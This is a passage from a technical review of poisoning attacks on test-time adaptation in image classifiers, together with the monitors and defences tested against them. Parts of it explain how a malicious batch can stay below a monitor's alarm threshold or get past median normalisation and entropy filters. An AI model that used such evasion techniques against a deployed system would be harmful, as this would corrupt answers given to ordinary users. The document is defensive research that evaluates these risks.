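where $P_k$ refers to batch $k$ and $P_0$ to the original data. Suppose 8% of the model's answers on the original data are uncertain but right. If 35% of its answers are uncertain in service, at least 27% should be wrong. If its original error rate was 15% and the operator tolerates an increase of 5 points, the monitor raises an alarm. (The real method also subtracts a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as more data arrives.)

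The margins hold at every time step at once, so the operator can check the monitor after each batch without increasing the chance of a false alarm over the model's lifetime. Schirmer and colleagues capped that chance at 20%. A test designed for a single use would give more and more false alarms if repeated on every batch.

Under the most severe noise in ImageNet-C, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for all four methods tested (TENT, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT), and it raised none on uncorrupted images. It also detected a model that had collapsed onto a single class after the experimenters set TENT's learning rate very high. The monitor could have missed this collapse, since it relies on the outputs of the failing model.

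None of these tests included an attacker. The monitor can miss an attack that makes the model confidently wrong. Suppose 35% of the model's answers after deployment are wrong but only 20% are uncertain. The bound then shows only that at least 12% are wrong, and the monitor raises no alarm.

The false-alarm guarantee doesn't help with this. It rests on the assumption that

$$\text{uncertain but right, in service} \;\le\; \text{uncertain but right, originally} \;+\; \text{confident but wrong, in service},$$

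with the shares in service averaged over the batches so far. Confident errors make the right-hand side larger, so the assumption becomes easier to satisfy as the attack gets worse. The guarantee limits unnecessary alarms, but it doesn't promise that the monitor will detect an attack.

The triggered attack could well stay below the threshold. It pushes the classifier towards confident answers on both the marked images and the attacker's own, which lowers the share of uncertain answers in the batch. The monitor also averages over all batches since deployment. If one batch in 20 is attacked and the error rate in that batch rises by 31 points, the average rises by 1.6 points, which is within the 5-point tolerance.

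Batch normalisation can also hide an attack from the monitor. After each update, the monitor runs the labelled images through the adapted model and resets its uncertainty threshold, which should reveal harmful changes to the parameters. But if the labelled images are in their own batch, their normalisation statistics will be clean, and the monitor will miss any effect the attack has through shared statistics. Schirmer and colleagues' ImageNet experiments don't test this, because they used ViT-Base, which has no batch normalisation. An operator could instead mix a few labelled images into live batches. Those images would reveal spillover, but would show the redirection of marked images only if they happened to carry the trigger themselves.

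The choice of signal also depends on the adaptation method. For T3A and STAD, two methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty gave such a loose bound that the monitor failed to raise an alarm under severe corruption. The distance from each image's features to the nearest class prototype worked better. A monitor that works with TENT therefore needs retesting before an operator uses it with another method.

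Schirmer and colleagues contrast their method with one by Bar, Shaer and Romano, which continuously tests for changes in the entropy of the model's predictions. This entropy test resembles a live version of EDD and might respond to a batch in which predictions for half the images have unusually high confidence. Its drawback is that entropy can change without any loss of accuracy, and TENT lowers entropy by design.

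### Testing detectability directly

EDD, ADI and label divergence measure how far the outputs moved, not whether an operator would have noticed. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that their tests don't cover every monitor, and leave detectors of change over time and of unusual internal features to future work. Detectors of change over time are particularly relevant because a small excess in each batch becomes easier to detect as batches accumulate.

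A tester could measure detectability by running real monitors on recorded traffic. The tester first runs each monitor on traffic that contains no attack but includes harmless changes, such as a new location or different weather, and sets its threshold so that it raises, say, one false alarm a month. The tester then replays the same traffic with the attack added, gives the monitor every image and output that an operator would see, and records how many marked images get the target label before the first alarm.

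This measures success and stealth on the same scale. It also distinguishes an attack that ends after one batch from one that continues for weeks, which matters because a monitor that needs seven batches to detect an attack can't stop one that succeeds in a single batch.

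## Testing the defences

The defences in this section act before the model answers, whereas a monitor raises an alarm only afterwards. They change the normalisation statistics, the images the model learns from, the speed of its weight updates, the victim's image, or the model the operator starts with.

### Mixing training and batch statistics

Schneider and colleagues blended training and batch statistics to cope with small batches. The same blend can serve as a defence, because the attacker has no influence over the training statistics. Wu and colleagues give them a fixed weight $\tau$:

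$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_{\text{train}} + (1-\tau)\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \tau\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + (1-\tau)\sigma^2_{\text{batch}}.$$

Working out the derivative as before gives the effect of input $j$ on the normalised value of input $i$:

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h_j} = -\frac{1-\tau}{m\,\bar\sigma}\left[1 + z_i\,\frac{h_j-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\bar\sigma}\right].$$

When the two sets of statistics are similar, the attack's effect is multiplied by $1-\tau$, so a weight of 0.6 leaves the attacker with about 40% of their former influence in each layer. An attacker with more images, or no limit on pixel changes, can compensate with a stronger attack.

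Wu and colleagues found that DIA distorts the last few normalisation layers far more than the rest, so they also tried using only training statistics in those layers. On ImageNet-C, with 20 malicious images in a batch of 200, the two measures together cut the success rate of DIA's single-image attack on a standard ResNet-50 by about 50 points, from almost 100%. Most of that reduction came from the change to the last layers. Accuracy fell by about two points. With 40 malicious images, however, the attack's success rate fell by only about 20 points.

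A higher weight would protect more, but accuracy drops sharply when the weight exceeds about 0.7. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the weight is hard to choose without knowing what conditions the model will encounter.

Rifat and colleagues found much smaller gains when they tested mixing against FCA, their indiscriminate attack. The table shows error rates on other people's CIFAR-10-C images when 20% of the batch is malicious.

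| Weight on training statistics | TeBN | TENT | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 38.9% | 38.0% | 40.2% | 37.3% |
| 0.4 | 37.7% | 35.3% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| 0.6 | 36.2% | 34.5% | 35.4% | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 34.2% | 33.6% | 35.3% | 35.0% |
| No attack, no defence | 20.0% | 19.7% | 23.1% | 19.7% |

For TENT, even the highest weight removed only about a quarter of the errors that the attack added. A weight of 0.8 was the best, or within 0.04 points of the best, for every adaptation method that Rifat and colleagues tried, so their figures hardly support their objection that the best weight differs between methods. A bigger problem is that they don't report error rates for each weight without an attack. Some of the remaining errors may come from the mixing itself.

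The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Wu and colleagues' mixing against both kinds of attack on the same network. On CIFAR-10-C with TeBN and 40 malicious images in 200, mixing cut the success rate of the single-image attack from 83.9% to 33.9%, but it lowered the error rate under the indiscriminate attack only from 31.0% to 28.0%. A weakened single-image attack fails if the image doesn't get the target label, but a weakened indiscriminate attack still causes many errors because any wrong label counts.

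Mixing also did harm in some cases that the average doesn't show. Under Gaussian noise, the error rate during the indiscriminate attack was 38.8% with mixing and 35.7% without it. Training statistics fit very noisy images badly, and at the highest severity that mismatch can cause more errors than the attacker's influence does.

A running average of the batch statistics did better than a fixed blend. It starts from the training statistics and gives each new batch a weight of 20%, so it gradually follows a change in conditions. In the same tests, it cut single-image success to 18.2% and the indiscriminate error rate to 21.7%. But malicious statistics also stay in the average, and when the attacker was present in every batch, the indiscriminate error rate rose to 28.8%. Not all of that increase comes from the retained statistics, because the error rate also rose by four points for TeBN, which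 keeps nothing from earlier batches.

All these attacks work without a trigger. Nguyen and Nguyen didn't test any form of statistic mixing against the triggered attack, although that attack relies on the same shared statistics.

### Using the median instead of the mean

Park and colleagues' own defence, median batch normalisation (MedBN), replaces the batch mean with the median. For $m$ values in a channel,

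$$\eta = \text{median}(h_1,\dots,h_m), \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m (h_k-\eta)^2, \qquad z_i = \frac{h_i-\eta}{\rho}.$$

One extreme value can move a mean as far as the attacker likes. Park and colleagues prove that the median can move only a limited distance as long as the attacker supplies fewer than half the values.

However, the proof covers only the centre of the distribution. The spread $\rho$ is still an average, so one extreme value can change it. In the earlier example with the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the median under Park and colleagues' definition is 6, and it stays at 6 when the last value rises to 16. But $\rho^2$ rises from 6 to 30, which moves the second input's normalised value from −0.82 to −0.37. Under ordinary normalisation, the same change moves it only from −0.45 to −0.56.

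Park and colleagues' results are nevertheless impressive. These are for TeBN at the highest corruption severity, with 40 malicious images in 200 on the CIFAR sets and 20 on ImageNet-C:

| Dataset | Normalisation | Single-image success | Error rate, indiscriminate attack | Error rate, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Mean | 83.9% | 31.0% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Median | 19.2% | 22.3% | 15.2% |
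| CIFAR-100-C | Mean | 91.8% | 59.8% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Median | 2.8% | 48.6% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | Mean | 97.8% | 81.5% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet-C | Median | 0.4% | 69.7% | 69.6% |

Without an attack, the median lowers accuracy by less than one point on the CIFAR sets and about three on ImageNet-C. Using a median for the spread as well cut the success rate of attacks on a single image to 2.9% on CIFAR-10-C, but it raised the ordinary error rate on ImageNet-C to 85.1%, so Park and colleagues rejected that version.

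Other researchers got much worse results from MedBN. In Nguyen and Nguyen's experiments on CIFAR-10-C, the triggered attack still succeeded 72–84% of the time. On average, MedBN cut the attack's success rate by about 12 percentage points with the wave trigger and 8 with the patch. Rifat and colleagues found MedBN largely ineffective against FCA.

One likely reason is how the attackers designed their images. Park and colleagues' attacker works out which pixels to change by calculating gradients through the median layers. A small change to a value that isn't the median leaves the median where it was. For such a value, the effect on another input is

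$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h_j} = -\frac{z_i z_j}{m\rho}.$$

The formula for ordinary normalisation had $1+z_iz_j$ in place of $z_iz_j$, where the 1 was the effect on the mean. An attacker could still shift the median by moving many images together, but the gradient barely reflects this. Nguyen and Nguyen, and Rifat and colleagues, avoid the problem by designing the malicious images on a model with ordinary normalisation and then submitting them to the model with MedBN. Distortions designed for the mean often work against the median too.

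If this explanation is right, Park and colleagues partly measured how hard their attack was to optimise. One of their results on CIFAR-100-C also suggests this. An attacker who controlled 40% of the batch and could change pixels without limit succeeded only 4.3% of the time, which is suspiciously low for so much control.

They also tried an attacker who adapts to the defence by keeping the median of the malicious images close to that of the benign ones. Against TENT with MedBN, this attack succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the ordinary version. Even with no defence, it was less than half as successful as the ordinary version. The extra condition weakened the attack itself, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who knows how to get around the median.

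The attacker's share of the batch matters too. Park and colleagues' theorem shows that the median's movement is finite, but it may not be small. Suppose the benign values follow a normal distribution and the attacker puts every malicious value far above them. With 20% of the batch, the attacker can move the median by about 0.3 standard deviations of the benign values, with 40% by almost one, and with half by any amount. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker supplied exactly half, so the theorem gives no protection in their experiments. But Rifat and colleagues' attacker supplied only 20%, so the share can't explain every failure.

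Two experiments would help separate these explanations. A tester could rerun DIA against MedBN with images designed on ordinary normalisation. They could also run the triggered attack against MedBN using 40% of the batch, a share at which it still succeeds about two-thirds of the time without a defence. Until then, the 72–84% range is the better guide for an operator worried about the triggered attack, and Park and colleagues' low success rates are best read as a lower bound on what DIA could achieve.

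### Discarding uncertain inputs

The entropy filters in EATA and SAR also remove malicious images from the update when the model is uncertain about them, as it is in Su and colleagues' high-entropy attack.

An attacker can get past filters that discard high-entropy images by crafting images the model classifies confidently. Nguyen and Nguyen found that their malicious images had lower entropy than benign ones, and the attack did about as well against EATA and SAR, which use such filters, as against methods without a filter. Park and colleagues found that DIA's malicious images also clustered at low entropy. When 20% of a batch was malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed the filters were malicious, compared with the 20% expected if images were discarded at random.

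Discarding the images classified with the highest confidence would be a poor defence. Adaptation methods rely on these images because their predicted labels are more often correct, and an attacker who knew about the rule could craft images that receive ordinary confidence scores.

The filters also act too late to stop an attack through batch normalisation. The model has to process an image before the filter can measure the entropy of the prediction, and by then the image has contributed to the batch statistics. EATA's filter keeps the image out of the gradient step but does not change those statistics. To remove the image's influence, the operator would have to drop it and process the rest of the batch again.

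Wu and colleagues tested ETA, which is EATA without the penalty on changes to important parameters, and their results only partly fit this account. On CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious images, DIA's attack on a single target image succeeded 89.9% of the time against ETA and 83.9% against TENT. On ImageNet-C, with five malicious images, it succeeded 41.3% of the time against ETA and 75.7% against TENT, but with 20 it succeeded almost every time against both. ETA's filtering may therefore raise the number of images an attacker needs without preventing the attack.

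*SoTTA* (2023) presents a method for noisy streams that keeps only images the model classifies confidently, and tests it on malicious inputs, among other conditions. In Park and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10-C, DIA's single-image attack succeeded against it only 21.5% of the time. The filter probably contributed little to this result, because SoTTA also keeps a running average of the batch statistics, and with that average alone the attack succeeded only 18.2% of the time.

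Rifat and colleagues found no such resistance. FCA produced an error rate of 38.4% with SoTTA, slightly higher than with TENT. Their paper describes SoTTA's filter and its search for stable parameters but not its running average, so they may have tested SoTTA without the part that protects it.

### Averaging the weights

CoTTA's moving average of the weights limits how far one batch can shift the model. In Nguyen and Nguyen's experiments, this defence reduced the triggered attack's success rate more than any other, to about 13% with either trigger. Without an attack, the model gave the target label to about 3% of marked images.

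A modified version of the attack raised success against CoTTA from 13% to about 41%, still less than half the rate against most undefended methods. The 41% isn't an upper limit, because Nguyen and Nguyen did not optimise the modified attack against CoTTA. The 13% measures CoTTA's resistance to an attacker who hasn't prepared for it.

CoTTA also did well against most attacks without a trigger, although the earlier results include exceptions on ImageNet-C and in federated TTA.

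Averaging the weights needn't reduce ordinary accuracy. In Su and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA made fewer errors than TENT when there was no attack. Nguyen and Nguyen don't report accuracy for CoTTA or any other added defence, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, was lost in achieving their 13% result.

Slow updating also delays adaptation to real changes. Suppose the average keeps 99% of its old value at each batch. Each batch then moves it 1% of the remaining way towards the new weights, so it takes 69 batches to get halfway. This limits an attacker who has a single batch, but it slows the response to sudden fog by just as much, and an attacker who pushes in the same direction for 69 batches still gets halfway.

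### Removing the trigger

A triggered attack needs a mark on the victim's image, so an operator can try to remove the mark. Februus, a defence against backdoors planted during training, looks for the part of an image that most influences the model's answer, cuts it out and fills the gap with plausible image content.

Nguyen and Nguyen tested Februus on CIFAR-10-C with the patch trigger. It reduced the attack's success rate from 79–93% to 51–66%, an average drop of 28 points. They don't explain why the defence failed so often. The reason may be that their patch appears in all four corners, so a method that removes only the most influential region could leave part of the trigger behind.

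Other triggers would be harder to remove. The wave pattern and WaNet, the warping trigger, both affect the whole picture, so there is no separate region to cut out. Nguyen and Nguyen report no test of Februus on the wave pattern. In the revised paper, WaNet's success rates without a defence range from 81% to almost 100%, so the triggered attack doesn't need a visible mark.

This defence has no altered region to remove in a class-wise attack, because the attacker leaves the victim's image unchanged. In a photograph of a stop sign, the part that most influences the answer is probably the sign itself, and cutting it out would remove the evidence the model needs. The same problem arises with DIA, RTTDP and FCA, which all change the answers on unaltered images.

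The malicious images contain small changes spread over the whole picture rather than a patch. Even when Februus removes a trigger completely, these images can still distort the batch statistics and change the classifier's answers on unmarked images. A tester should therefore measure spillover with the defence switched on, as well as the success rate on marked images.

Trigger removal can also harm ordinary users, because the operator doesn't know which images are marked and has to process them all. In a small picture, the most influential region may cover most of the object. Without accuracy figures for unmarked images, we can't tell whether the 28-point reduction is worthwhile.

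### Starting from an adversarially trained model

In adversarial training, the developer trains a model on images altered to fool it, so that small alterations change its features less. Wu and colleagues reasoned that such a model's batch statistics should also be harder to disturb. They downloaded two adversarially trained ResNet-50s and tested them against DIA's single-image attack on ImageNet-C with TeBN.

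With eight malicious images in 200, the attack succeeded about 80 percentage points less often on these models than on a standard ResNet-50. With 32, it still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Combining the models with statistic mixing worked better than either defence alone. At a weight of 0.6, the attack succeeded only about 20% of the time with 20 malicious images.

Park et al. and Rifat et al. object that adversarial training requires access to the training process, which an operator who uses TTA usually lacks. Such an operator can't retrain an existing model but can still download one that is already adversarially trained, as Wu et al. did. The objection is stronger for specialised tasks such as reading medical scans, where there may be no suitable model to download.

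The loss in accuracy from using a robust model varies with the data. On ImageNet-C, the two robust models were about ten points less accurate than the standard one without adaptation, but TTA closed the gap. On CIFAR-100-C, the robust models remained less accurate even with TTA. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a standard network was 94.8% accurate, while three adversarially trained networks of the same type were 87–88% accurate. TENT raised the accuracy of those three networks to 88–93%. An operator whose images are mostly clear would therefore lose accuracy in normal use in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen.

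Wu and colleagues tested this defence only against the single-image attack, so its effect on a triggered attack is unknown. It might help more against a triggered attack, which alters its malicious images by at most 16/255, whereas DIA could alter its images without limit. But a model that resists small alterations may still respond strongly to a visible patch.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) introduces SAFER to protect adaptation on "adversarially contaminated streams". SAFER wraps an existing TTA method in an ensemble that combines predictions on randomly altered copies of the inputs, using their reliability as a guide. It doesn't require a different starting model.

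When a stream contains malicious images, the model may misclassify those images themselves, or it may misclassify ordinary images because malicious ones are in the batch. An ensemble could reduce the first kind of error without reducing the second. If all the copies of a victim's image share a batch with the attacker's images, the same distorted statistics affect every copy, and the model may give them all the same wrong label. Before relying on SAFER against a class-wise or triggered attack, an evaluator needs results that count errors on ordinary images and, for a targeted attack, how often those images get the target label.

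### What a defence test has to include

To test against an attacker who knows the defence, the tester should design the attack on both the defended model and an undefended copy, then report whichever version does more harm. Both are necessary because, as MedBN shows, attacking the defended model directly can be the weaker option. An attack adapted to the defence should do at least as well as the ordinary one. If it does worse, or if success stays near zero as the attacker gains more images and a larger pixel budget, the tester should suspect that the attack is flawed before crediting the defence.

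A defence can stop triggered attacks but not class-wise ones, as trigger removal does. The tester should therefore run both kinds on the same network, with the same attacker's share and pixel budget, and score each by its own success rate. No experiment described above does this. The median, entropy filters and averaged weights have been tested with and without a trigger, but in papers that use different networks and attackers. None of those papers measures how often a chosen source class gets a chosen target label.

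The tester should also vary the share of the batch that the attacker controls. Nguyen and Nguyen test the added defences with half the batch malicious, which may make a defence look worse than it would be in ordinary traffic. In their revised paper, the attack still averaged about 60% success against undefended classifiers when the share varied at random between 10% and 50%, so that range would be a useful test for defences too.

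Testers need to measure a defence's accuracy without an attack, both on clean images and on each kind of corruption, because a defence such as statistic mixing can improve accuracy on blurred images but reduce it on noisy ones. They should compare the defended model with a frozen model as well as with undefended adaptation. Freezing the parameters and statistics blocks every attack that works through the batch, so a defence is worth using only if it keeps the model more accurate than a frozen one.
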